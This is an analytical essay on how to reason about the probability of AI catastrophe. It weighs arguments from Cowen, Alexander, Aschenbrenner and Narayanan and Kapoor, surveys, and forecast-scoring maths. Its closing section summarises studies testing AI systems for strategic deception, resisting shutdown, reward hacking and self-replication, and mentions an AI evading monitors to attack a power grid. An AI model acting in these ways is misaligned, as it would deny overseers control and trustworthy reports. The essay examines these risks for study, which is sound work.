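The blogger Scott Alexander thought that Cowen had made a simple error, which he named the *safe uncertainty fallacy* in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain and nobody can predict anything about it, it will be fine. Alexander looked for a better argument behind Cowen's words and found three candidates, which he tested on an imaginary case where astronomers spot a 100-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth.

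The first candidate relies on a low base rate. Things hardly ever threaten to wipe out humanity, so the chance that AI will do it starts out very low, and only strong arguments could raise it. The future of AI is too uncertain for anyone to have strong arguments, so the estimate stays low. Astronomers could ignore the starship by the same reasoning, but no starship has ever visited Earth, so they have no base rate to start from. Alexander thinks there is no base rate for AI either. One person could count a hundred major inventions, none of which killed everybody, and get a rate near 0%, while another could count the dozen or so times that a more intelligent human species replaced an earlier one and get a rate near 100%.

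The second candidate treats extinction as one of many equally likely outcomes, so if humanity dies in one of 100 possible futures, the chance of extinction is 1%. The aliens might want to share their technology, study people, buy uranium, make religious converts or settle on Venus, and killing everyone is one more item on the list. Adding another hundred reasons for the visit would then halve the estimated risk. Alexander objects that the items on such a list are neither equally specific nor equally likely, so counting them doesn't produce probabilities. This candidate is the closest to Cowen's remark that the danger from AI is on a par with other distant possibilities.

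The last candidate is to treat an unproven danger as having zero probability. Alexander recalls doctors who found no studies of whether the new coronavirus spread between people and told the public there was no evidence that it did, although there was also no evidence that it didn't. Without proof either way, he says, people have to make a best guess, usually from similar cases. For example, an untested drug probably doesn't cure cancer, because most things don't. He isn't sure which cases resemble the starship, but he wouldn't conclude from that that there is zero chance it kills everyone.

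All three objections are sound, but they only address the step from ignorance to a low probability. Cowen expects great upheaval and recommends going ahead because of what he thinks we would lose by waiting. He never says that AI will be fine because its effects are uncertain. Alexander's reply doesn't discuss the end of stability, the benefits or China. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* reports that Cowen complained about such omissions, saying his critics had not reasoned from history or dealt with China.

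Alexander also objects that Cowen calls existential risk a "distant possibility" without giving a number, and this complaint is harder to answer. The phrase could mean 1%, the 5–10% that Alexander cites as the typical estimate of AI researchers, or even Alexander's own 33%. A reader who doesn't know which cannot tell whether the danger is small enough to accept for the benefits.

### Why ignorance does not mean 50% either

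Astral Codex Ten also contains a rule for total ignorance. If someone asks how likely it is that bloxors are greeblic, and both words are nonsense, the right answer is 50%. Alexander says anyone who gives a different figure is no longer relying on uncertainty alone and has to argue for it.

This applies an old rule called the *principle of indifference*: when nothing favours one possibility over another, give them all the same probability. The rule works well for dice, because everybody agrees that a die has six faces. Nobody agrees on how many possibilities the future has. Here are two ways of dividing up the same future, leaving aside extinctions that people bring about with AI on purpose:

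| Possibilities | Chance that AI causes extinction |
|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction; AI doesn't cause human extinction | 1 in 2, or 50% |
| AI never becomes able to overpower people; it becomes able to, but people keep control of it; it escapes control and leaves people alive; it escapes control and kills everyone | 1 in 4, or 25% |

Both lists cover everything that could happen, and the person using them knows no more in one case than in the other. If he splits the first of the four possibilities into "the science is too hard" and "governments ban it", the chance of extinction falls to 20%. By continuing to split possibilities, he could get it to 1%. Alexander's own rule has the same fault he found in the hundred stories about the starship.

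He could reply that yes-or-no questions are special, but each of the four possibilities can be phrased as one, such as "Will AI remain unable to overpower people?" or "Will it become able to and stay under control?" Someone who answers 50% to all four has assigned a total probability of 200% to outcomes of which exactly one will happen.

Requiring the possibilities to be equally specific doesn't help. Suppose somebody knows only that superhuman AI will take between 1 and 10 years to build. If he treats every length of time in that range as equally likely, the chance that it takes two years or less is 1/9, or about 11%. But he could instead assume that researchers will complete a fixed share of the work each year, somewhere between a tenth and all of it, and treat every share in that range as equally likely. Finishing within two years means doing at least half of the work each year, and the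 chance of that is 0.5/0.9, or about 56%. Years and speeds describe the same facts, and he has no reason to treat one rather than the other as evenly distributed.

Alexander didn't get his 33% from this rule. He says he thought about the question a great deal. He is right that Cowen needs an argument for calling catastrophe distant, but Alexander would need one for 50% as well.

### What an agnostic can conclude

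Someone who claims to be agnostic about AI might mean that they spread their credence evenly over a list of possibilities. They might instead mean that they have a range of credences, for example that the chance of catastrophe is between 1% and 25%, and that nothing they know favours any figure in that range. Or they might refuse to give any probability at all. These attitudes have very different consequences for policy.

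Suppose that a catastrophe would cost the world £100 trillion. A programme of safety tests costs £1 trillion and would cut the probability of the catastrophe by a fifth. If that probability is *p*, the programme's expected saving is

*p* × 1/5 × £100 trillion,

so it is worth its price whenever *p* is above 5%.

| What the agnostic believes | Expected saving | Is the programme worth £1 trillion? |
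|---|---|---|
| Even spread over 4 possibilities, so *p* is 25% | £5 trillion | Yes |
| Even spread over 100 possibilities, so *p* is 1% | £0.2 trillion | No |
| *p* is anywhere from 1% to 25% | £0.2 trillion to £5 trillion | He can't say |
| No probability | None that he can calculate | He can't say |

Assigning equal probability to each possibility on a list always gives a definite answer, but the answer depends on how one divides the future into possibilities. A government that adopted this kind of agnosticism would end up arguing about which possibilities to list.

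An agnostic who uses a range of probabilities gets an answer only when the right decision is the same across the whole range. He cannot say whether to spend £1 trillion on the tests. If they cost only £100 billion, he should buy them, because they would be worth the money even if the probability of catastrophe were 1%. If the only way to cut the risk by a fifth were a slowdown that cost £10 trillion, he should refuse, because that would be worth the money only if catastrophe were more than 50% likely. Cowen's conclusion could be defended in this way, but the defence would need an upper limit on the probability and a high estimate of what slowing down costs. Both need arguments beyond the claim that nobody can foresee the future. When the right decision varies across the range, the agnostic needs a further rule for choosing, and there are several.

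The person who assigns no probability to an AI catastrophe can conclude the least. He can't call a catastrophe unlikely, but he also can't say that the benefits of AI are worth the danger, since that also depends on the odds. He can recommend a policy that turns out at least as well as the alternatives whatever happens, but few AI policies are like that, because nearly every safeguard gives up some benefit in the futures where AI would have been harmless. He can also appeal to principles that don't involve probabilities, such as that nobody may endanger others without their consent, or that people should be free to invent things.

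Cowen moves between these positions. When he writes that no one can foresee the future of AI, he seems to be refusing to give a probability, and he uses that refusal against people who fear extinction. But when he calls extinction a distant possibility, he is giving a vague probability. If nobody can judge the odds, he has no basis for the word "distant".

### Control without prediction

Aschenbrenner, who later founded an AI hedge fund, replied to Cowen in 2023 from a position much closer to Cowen's. He agrees that AI will change the world, that the good will probably outweigh the bad, that America must stay ahead of China, and that an international agreement to stop is unrealistic. He shares Cowen's uncertainty and wouldn't put much weight on any specific scenario. But he still puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 5% over 20 years, and finds that frightening.

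Aschenbrenner compares AI with nuclear weapons. During the Cold War, he writes, stray geese nearly set off early-warning systems, which could have led America to launch its nuclear weapons. An officer could have argued for safeguards without predicting the geese, knowing only that the weapons were enormously powerful and that something might set them off by mistake. Aschenbrenner thinks that advanced AI will be more powerful than any weapon, and that developers have no convincing plan for controlling systems that surpass people.

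He wanted a crash programme of alignment research, modelled on the American effort to speed up Covid vaccines. He also wanted independent auditors to test powerful models. If an auditor found that a model could do catastrophic damage, for example by helping to build a biological weapon, the company would not release it until it passed safety checks. He thought the six-month pause that others were then calling for would achieve little, but that a pause might be justified later.

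These proposals are compatible with Cowen's claim that stability is ending and with most of what he says about China, so a person can accept those claims and still want to hold back a particular model. Cowen's argument reminds Aschenbrenner of the German health minister, who in March 2020 said that Covid was nothing to worry about and then, within about two days, that nobody could do anything about it. Neither view gave him a reason to act. It would be unfair to say the same of Cowen, who has paid for alignment research. He and Aschenbrenner differ over how much more to do, and over whether a company should keep a model off the market if it fails a test.

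Aschenbrenner also disputes the claim that nobody can predict how AI will develop. A year earlier, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run a large charitable funder, had argued that AI as capable as people might arrive soon. Cowen answered that such forecasts made his head hurt. AI then improved quickly. According to Aschenbrenner, the people who had predicted this were largely the ones building AI, and many of them now worried about controlling it.

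Their success counts against the broadest version of Cowen's claim, but predicting that a larger model will be more capable is different from predicting what a society will do with it. A printer in 1460 could have foreseen cheaper books without foreseeing Martin Luther. If controlling AI is mostly an engineering problem, as Aschenbrenner thinks, then people who understand the machines can say something useful about it in advance. But their expertise may not help them predict the outcome if control depends mainly on how governments, companies and rivals behave.

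One philosophical defence of Cowen draws on David Hume, who held that people learn what causes what from experience, not from reasoning alone. Nobody has any experience of a superintelligent machine, so even a careful argument that one would destroy humanity goes beyond anything anyone has observed. In his essay *Of Commerce* (1752), Hume warned against connecting too long a chain of consequences, because something is sure to upset it. In his history of England, events that look like one ruler's doing turn out to depend on laws, markets, customs and luck. On this view, Cowen is right to bring up China and Taiwan, which may matter more to the outcome than anything in the design of AI. Cowen himself appeals to Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no single mind can gather the knowledge that a whole society uses, and to Karl Popper, who argued that nobody can predict history because it depends on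 future discoveries.

An empiricist has to be just as strict about optimistic predictions. Nobody has experience of a superintelligent machine that turned out to be safe. If long chains of consequences deserve suspicion, so does the one in which America builds AI first, keeps its lead, and thereby makes the world safer. Hume's warning is a reason to be less sure, whether someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% or 90%.

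### Cowen's view in 2026

Cowen now rejects catastrophe scenarios more firmly than he did in 2023, when he called extinction a distant possibility, like every other future. In February 2026 he said on The Long Game's *AI With a Western Soul* (2026) that people run to extreme theories, such as that AI will kill everyone or put everyone out of work, and that he didn't think either was "close to being true". When asked about losing control of AI, he said that humans have never controlled the world. Humans don't control the weather or history, but they have so far been able to switch off their machines.

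The philosophical essay on high-stakes uncertainty asks whether people who dismiss the risk from AI think it is negligible, or think it is real but should be ignored. By 2026 Cowen seemed closer to the first view. In the same interview, he also forecast that AI will not have changed the world much in five years but will have changed it greatly in 10 or 15, that it will never advance rapidly by improving itself without human help, and that there is a 10% chance that China's leaders will reject AI because it threatens their authority. He may be right, but somebody who believes that nobody can predict even the medium-term effects of AI should not be making such forecasts. He still called the outcome highly uncertain, comparing the present to the years after the American Revolution, when the country had to build new institutions and could easily have built them badly.

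Cowen has not changed his view on whether anyone can stop AI. When his post first appeared, The Free Press reprinted it with an editor's introduction that took him to mean that AI "cannot and will not be stopped". In the summer of 2026 he wrote in The Free Press that "not much" could stop AI or slow it significantly. He argued that even if some of the big AI companies went bankrupt, the foundations of the technology would survive and grow, as Amazon and Google kept growing after the dot-com crash. But a market crash is different from a decision to slow down. A few weeks later the heads of the largest AI companies endorsed a slower pace, which suggests that they partly control the speed, though endorsing a slowdown is far from carrying one out.

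Cowen's position on China has changed the most, and it now gives less support to his conclusion. *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* (Cowen, 2026) still warns in its standfirst that America's enemies will not slow AI down even if its own government does. But on The Long Game he said that America will not beat China, and that even a big lead would last only two or three years, in which America would do little with it. If a lead of that size is worth so little, America can't lose much by giving up a few months of it for safety tests. In 2023 he had ruled out international cooperation on AI. Now he expects America and China to work together against terrorist groups and troublesome smaller powers, though he didn't suggest a treaty on AI. He would still be extremely uncomfortable with China being ahead, and he would keep the limits on selling it advanced chips, so he would still see a long slowdown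 by America alone as a serious loss.

The biggest risk, Cowen writes in Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026), is that the government with the most powerful AI "becomes the bad guy itself". He has the United States in mind, and gives the Vietnam War as an example of the harm it can do. He recommends faster technological progress and prudence in buying the technology for the armed forces. Fortune (2026) reported in May that he told a New York conference AI would change most jobs without causing mass unemployment. As with other AI catastrophes, nobody can prove that a powerful government will become dangerous in this way. Cowen still takes the possibility seriously enough to want prudence, so he doesn't treat ignorance of the future as a reason to ignore every danger in it.

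*The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (Yglesias, 2026) reports that Cowen's latest challenge to people who fear AI is to turn their fears into forecasts that an investor could use. Yglesias answers that the investment advice he has had from such people was mostly optimistic, such as to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and that it paid off well.

That advice is consistent with fearing extinction. Suppose somebody thinks that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and a 90% chance of making the world rich. Money will be no use to her if everyone dies, so she should buy shares in case the world gets rich. Cowen's challenge is stronger against people who expect visible trouble first, such as a series of accidents that frightens investors, because they could bet on a fall in share prices and still have time to spend the profits.

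## Whether estimates of AI catastrophe are good enough to act on

We can conclude very little about policy without estimating the probability of AI catastrophe, but critics often object that any such estimate is a guess. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make this objection at length in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that nobody has justified a forecast of human extinction from AI well enough for a government to restrict people's freedom because of it. They don't object in principle to giving probabilities for events that have never happened, and they think such forecasts may help companies.

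### What a probability can rest on

On their account, a forecaster who wants to convince a sceptic can use past cases, a theory or personal judgement. A car insurer uses past cases when it estimates a driver's crash risk from the records of similar drivers. Sherlock Holmes uses a theory in one Conan Doyle story. He has deduced that a thief is hunting for a jewel inside one of six busts of Napoleon, so he can calculate that his stakeout has exactly a two in three chance of catching the man. A forecaster with neither records nor a theory can offer only personal judgement, which the sceptic has to take on trust.

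Past cases help only if they resemble the new one. The cases a forecaster treats as similar are called a *reference class*, and there is seldom one right choice. When people wondered in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro, no country had ever done so. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasters, pointed out that they could still compare it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements, or forced changes of currency. To estimate the risk of extinction from AI, people have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main unknowns.

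Estimates of asteroid risk are better founded than estimates of AI catastrophe. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to impacts too large and rare for anyone to have seen. Physicists can then use theory and data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin harvests everywhere. Even these estimates leave out whether people would manage to deflect the asteroid, which can't be estimated from data.

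Extrapolation is much less reliable when the danger comes from people. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal took a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, which found that attacks became rarer at a regular rate as they got deadlier, and extended the trend to an attack that killed everybody. This gave a chance of 3 in a billion over 50 years, which titotal advises nobody to take very seriously. The trend held over a thousandfold range of deaths, and titotal had to extend it another ten-millionfold. If the trend bends very slightly downwards beyond the data, the true figure could be a thousand times lower. Its slope also changed over the years. For AI there is no trend to extend, because AI has caused too few deaths, and those deaths involved today's systems, not the future ones people fear.

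Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree. The problem is also worse for some parts of the question than for others. *Dissolving AI Risk* used a survey of 42 people interested in the subject, who gave a probability for each step of an argument much like Carlsmith's. Nearly all agreed that people would have strong incentives to build highly capable AI, and companies' spending on it is good evidence for that. They disagreed most about whether AI systems that had escaped control would permanently take power from humanity. The average answer was 57%, but among the 14 who called themselves experts it was 76%. That step has no past cases, and it accounts for almost all the difference between the two groups' overall estimates.

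### Forecasts from 2022 to 2026

The most elaborate attempt to collect good judgements was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were a mix of specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease, and *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. They worked in teams and could win money for accuracy and for persuading others. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers planned for the specialists' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill to bring everyone to similar estimates.

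That mostly didn't happen. The median specialist put human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%, according to the organisers' announcement, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. For extinction caused by AI, the estimates were:

| Group | A quarter of them were at or below | Median | A quarter of them were at or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
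| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

An AI expert at the 75th percentile of their group therefore put the risk at least 100 times as high as a superforecaster at the 25th percentile of theirs. The organisers reported that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found speculation that anyone might offer, such as that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster. Months of paid debate would probably have shifted people's views more if they had disagreed about facts they could look up.

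Later surveys have produced an even wider spread of estimates. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting on existential risk surveyed attendees and published 59 of the replies in *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the opinions of an audience at Harvard. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and published its latest estimates of catastrophe in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

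| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction, or permanent and severe loss of power for humanity | 5% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent loss of power before 2100, with no cause specified | 25% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | Nearly the same question as the researchers' | about 50% |
| LEAP experts, May and June 2026 | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2100, if AI progresses slowly until 2030 | 2% |
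| LEAP experts, May and June 2026 | The same, if AI progresses rapidly until 2030 | 10% |

The differences partly reflect who was asked. People go to a meeting on existential risk because they already worry about it, and one reader of the safety leaders' survey complained that the organisers had chosen guests whose views resembled their own. Even in this group, estimates ranged from 5% to 95%. Some insiders have given figures well above the group's median. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and a reported 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Williams's figure assumes no regulation or coordinated slowdown, and Irving's has no timeframe.

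Estimates of AI catastrophe can depend more on how the question is asked than on who answers it. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 2%. It then gave people from the same sample some examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. titotal explains this as *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to numbers one has just been thinking about. At least one of the two answers must be wrong by a huge factor, and the experiment doesn't show which.

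By September 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared them with the predictions. AI had improved faster than most participants expected. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI reached on four tests, and specialists had given 24.6%. Superforecasters had given 2.3% to one of those results, a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. Across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did no better than a simple rule that extended current trends. Newer forecasts may also underestimate progress. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* judged from recent test results that the median expert was substantially underestimating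 it.

The AI experts' forecasts of AI progress were less wrong than the superforecasters'. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to give the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk more weight than the experts' higher ones, which relied on earlier research in which trained forecasters had beaten specialists. But the result doesn't show that the experts are right about extinction. Participants who were more accurate in the short run did not consistently expect more or less long-run danger than the others, and someone can expect AI to become very capable and still expect people to control it.

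The LEAP estimates give some idea of how much the mistake could matter. Suppose a panellist accepts both medians for 2100 and considers only slow and rapid progress. If she gives rapid progress a 20% chance, her estimate of an AI-related catastrophe is

80% × 2% + 20% × 10% = 3.6%.

If she then gives rapid progress a 60% chance, the estimate rises to 6.8%. This change is substantial but much smaller than the gap between the estimates of the tournament's experts and superforecasters.

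The same panel also estimated the probability of a far smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster said 70%. Cyberattacks and infrastructure failures have happened before, so forecasters have past cases to work from, and the two groups' estimates are much closer together.

### Whether anyone would notice an overestimate

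People often trust forecasters with good records, even those who can't explain their estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a record is no help with very rare events, since a forecaster could exaggerate the probability of all of them and still have an excellent record. They support this with a thought experiment in which two forecasters, here called Faye and Grant, know the true probability of every event they forecast. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Faye always reports the true probability. Grant does too, unless it is below 1%, in which case he reports 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event.

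A common way to grade forecasts is the *logarithmic score*, the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.1%, and Faye forecasts 0.1% while Grant forecasts 1%. If it doesn't happen, Faye scores −0.001 and Grant −0.010, so she gains 0.009 on him. If it does happen, she scores −6.9 and he scores −4.6, so she loses 2.3. Faye scores better on average, but her lead grows slowly, and one such event that happens can cancel her gains from about 250 that don't.

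Faye and Grant also differ on only one event in a hundred. If ε is the lowest probability that Grant will give, her average lead per forecast is about

ε²/4 = 0.01²/4 = 0.000025.

A single forecast's score typically varies by about 0.5, or 20,000 times as much. Narayanan and Kapoor use a rough formula, 1/ε⁴, to estimate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that Faye outscores Grant. They get about a trillion with the *Brier score*, another common measure, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome. They conclude that nobody could ever detect such an exaggeration.

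These numbers depend on an assumption that is easy to miss, which is that Faye and Grant forecast *different* events. Faye might then draw many close elections, on which even a perfect forecaster scores badly, while Grant draws near-certainties. Nearly all the forecasts in the hundred million are there to average out that luck. In a tournament, people answer the same questions, and the luck cancels. On 99 events out of 100 Faye and Grant give identical answers and get identical scores. The gap between them then typically varies by only about 0.005 per event, and the number of forecasts needed is

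(1.645 × 0.005 / 0.000025)² ≈ 110,000,

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to 95% confidence. This calculation is new and doesn't come from Narayanan and Kapoor. The same change brings the Brier figure down from a trillion to roughly 100,000.

Even 110,000 is far more questions than any tournament has asked, but most of them concern events on which Faye and Grant agree, so they don't help compare the two. Only about 1,100 concern events with a true probability below 1%, so an organiser who asked only about these rare events would need little more than a thousand questions. Larger exaggerations take fewer questions to detect. Suppose Grant gives a 1% probability to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million, and none of them happens. If 1% had been right each time, the chance of seeing none would have been 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.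 A test of that size is expensive but possible, as long as the questions can be settled within a few years.

The tendency such a test would look for seems real. titotal imagines asking a friend how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. The friend knows nothing about volcanoes, thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure of anything, and says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his cautious answer is about 700 times too high.

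But a forecaster could pass a test on hundreds of rare eruptions, market crashes and coups and still be badly wrong about AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study drafted mostly by language models, makes a similar point about predictions of when AI will match people. Someone who is reliable on short, precise questions may be unreliable on long, vague ones. This is the reference class problem again, applied to the forecaster instead of the event, and adding more test questions doesn't solve it. The proof about rare events adds less to Narayanan and Kapoor's case than they suggest, because their case already depends on an AI catastrophe being unlike other events.

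### What doubt about a model does to an estimate

A forecaster who has a model of AI risk should also allow for the chance that the model is wrong. Suppose a sceptic's model puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1%. He is 90% confident in the model, and he thinks that if it is wrong the risk is 20%. His overall estimate should be

90% × 0.1% + 10% × 20% ≈ 2.1%.

That is 21 times his model's estimate, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that he is mistaken. To keep the total below 0.2%, he would have to be about 99.5% sure of his model, and few people can be that sure of any theory about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

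The same doubt also lowers very high estimates. Someone whose model gives a 95% chance of doom, and who makes the same allowance for error, should say

90% × 95% + 10% × 20% = 87.5%.

So uncertainty makes extreme estimates less extreme, whether they are high or low. It can make the danger look smaller as well as larger, which people who appeal to it sometimes overlook. The size and direction of the change depend on how likely the forecaster thinks catastrophe is if the model is wrong. A forecaster whose model gives 5%, and who sees a 10% chance that the model is wrong and the risk is really 0.1%, ends up at about 4.5%. Narayanan and Kapoor add that no model can calculate the chance that it is itself mistaken, so the 10% is a guess too. These sums show how hard it is to justify a confident 0.1% or 95%, but they don't supply a better estimate.

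The sceptic could now report either his *mean*, 2.1%, or his *median*, which is still 0.1% because he thinks it more likely than not that the risk is that low. Such gaps can be large in practice. Among the AI researchers who answered the question about extinction or loss of power in 2023, the median was 5% but the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave much higher figures.

*Dissolving AI Risk* argues that "means are misleading" here. Its author drew answers at random from the 42 replies, one for each step, multiplied them together, and repeated this 5,000 times. The risk was below 3% in about half of the results and 50% or more in about 5%. The essay's main conclusion is that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, even though a simple average of the results would be around 15%.

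The method comes from work on why nobody has found aliens. Suppose a coin toss decided whether there were 10 billion alien civilisations or none. The average would be 5 billion, but an empty sky shouldn't be surprising, because there was a 50% chance of it. The average is misleading here because it is a number of civilisations, while the question is how likely it is that there are any. With AI, the quantity being averaged is already a probability. If a coin toss decided between certain catastrophe and perfect safety, the average risk would be 50%, which is also the chance of catastrophe.

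Someone who has to act before learning which world this is should therefore use the mean. The median shows which kind of world is more common, but it can't be used to calculate expected value. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring biases forecasters towards the high end of their range. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anybody who says 0% about something that then happens, so they say an unsure forecaster does best to report the higher end. But they correctly say in a footnote that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the mean. The sceptic above would do best in expectation by reporting 2.1%, not 20%. That is high compared with his median, but not an exaggeration.

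The random draws also become unreliable if the answers to different steps are connected, as acknowledged in the essay. Suppose there are two steps. Half the people surveyed think AI is dangerous and say 90% to both, and the other half say 10% to both. Their own estimates of catastrophe are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. If the computer mixes their answers at random, it gets 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%, which average 25%. The two 9% results combine a 90% answer with a 10% answer, although nobody surveyed gave that combination. Mixing also makes extreme results in either direction less common. The essay's finding that half of all worlds are low-risk may still hold, but the exact shares depend on the steps being unrelated, and something like the difficulty of controlling AI could easily affect several of them at once.

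### Using numbers that may be wrong

A government that ignores these estimates still has to decide how seriously to take the danger, and disagreements about that are easier to see in numbers than in words. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call people optimists only if their figure were about a thousand times lower. They rightly use the story to show that people interpret numbers in wildly different ways. But if Khan had said only that she was optimistic, nobody would have noticed how far her view was from theirs.

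Numbers also let people check their beliefs against each other. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of extinction through AI at 1 in a million. She adds that if AI were used to shut down a country's power grid for a day, she would raise it to 1 in 1,000, and that such an attack has a 1% chance of happening. Then her estimate today has to be at least

1% × 1/1,000 = 1 in 100,000,

which is ten times what she said. She may decide to change any of the three figures. If she had called extinction "very unlikely" and the attack "worrying", she would have had no way to find the inconsistency.

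Narayanan and Kapoor also need some kind of estimate. They write that restrictions on AI development are "likely to increase" existential risk, and leave the argument for a later essay. One reader asked how they could know this if the risk is too uncertain to estimate. They could answer that the direction of an effect is easier to judge than its size, as a doctor may know that smoking shortens a patient's life without knowing by how much. That answer is reasonable, but people who think restrictions would reduce the risk can give it too. Narayanan and Kapoor would still put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict others. That is a view about what governments owe their citizens, and it doesn't depend on the forecasts.

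They also recommend a paper by Friedman and Zeckhauser, who explain why two forecasts with the same probability can call for different policies. Confidence in an estimate matters separately from its size, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI forecasts do badly both on their basis in evidence and on how far reasonable people disagree. As with the untested bridge, however, poor confidence can be a reason to find out more. Recall the £1 trillion programme of safety tests, which is worth its price only if the probability of catastrophe is above 5%. Imagine two dangers that both have an overall probability of 2.1%:

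- The first is well understood, and more research would leave the figure at 2.1%. The government shouldn't buy the programme, and it has no reason to pay for research either.
- The second has a 90% chance of being a 0.1% risk and a 10% chance of being a 20% risk. The government shouldn't buy the programme yet. But if research showed that the risk was 20%, the programme would save £4 trillion for £1 trillion. A 10% chance of gaining £3 trillion is worth £300 billion, so the government should be willing to spend up to that much to find out, provided that it would get the answer in time.

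*Dissolving AI Risk* similarly recommends that funders spend much more on finding out whether the risk is high or low. That advice holds even if one rejects the 1.6% estimate.

Governments also need to know how much a policy would change the risk, and Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to estimate how outcomes differ under different policies. The LEAP medians are 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress, but governments can't treat the eight-point difference as the benefit of a slowdown. Progress might be slow because the science is hard, or because governments held companies back while the science was ready. A rival that ignored the limits would be far more dangerous in the second case.

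## What counts as evidence before the harm has happened

Money spent on finding out whether a danger is real is wasted unless the danger leaves some trace before it arrives. Engineers learn from collapsed bridges, and Britain's drug regulators learned from thalidomide. Nobody could learn from human extinction, and evidence from a catastrophe that people survived would come too late for a policy meant to prevent it. So governments have to use partial signs to decide whether to act.

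A scenario gains support when researchers identify the conditions it requires, check them, and find that they hold. The power grid scenario, for example, requires an AI system that can avoid detection by the people monitoring it and keep copies of itself running elsewhere. Researchers can test today's models for both abilities. But a test provides evidence only if some possible results would count against the scenario. No result would do so for someone who treats bad behavior as a sign of danger and good behavior as a sign that the model is hiding something.

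Listing the warning signs beforehand makes it harder for people to decide after an accident that it clearly foreshadowed catastrophe or clearly meant nothing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* separates *indicators*, which are patterns that would be worrying if observed, from *indications*, which are documented cases of those patterns. It also grades the situation from level 0, normal operation, to level 5, where the means of controlling AI have fundamentally failed.

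### The evidence for loss of control

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) carried out a check of this kind in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They defined loss of control as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer what their system does, and they concentrated on systems that seek power and resist correction. They used published accounts of how this might happen to identify eight properties that such a system would need. They then assessed 19 studies that had tested for these properties. Some studies had tested for more than one, so there were 25 assessments in total.

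For each assessment, three of the authors separately asked whether the experiment really measured the property, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. They answered each question "reasonable", "caution" or "insufficient". A single "insufficient" made the evidence *speculative*. Evidence rated mostly "caution" was *weakly plausible* if it was evidence for the property and *weakly implausible* if it was evidence against it. Only evidence rated mostly "reasonable" could be *highly plausible* or *highly implausible*.

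| Property | Assessments for | Assessments against | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency: makes plans and carries them out on its own | 3 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication: makes and maintains copies of itself | 1 | 1 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation: pursues a wrong goal that looked right in training | 1 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion: changes people's minds | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
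| Reward hacking: earns its reward in ways the designers did not intend | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation: resists being shut down | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness: knows what it is and what situation it is in, and uses this | 3 | 3 | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception: creates false beliefs to get something | 6 | 1 | Weakly plausible |

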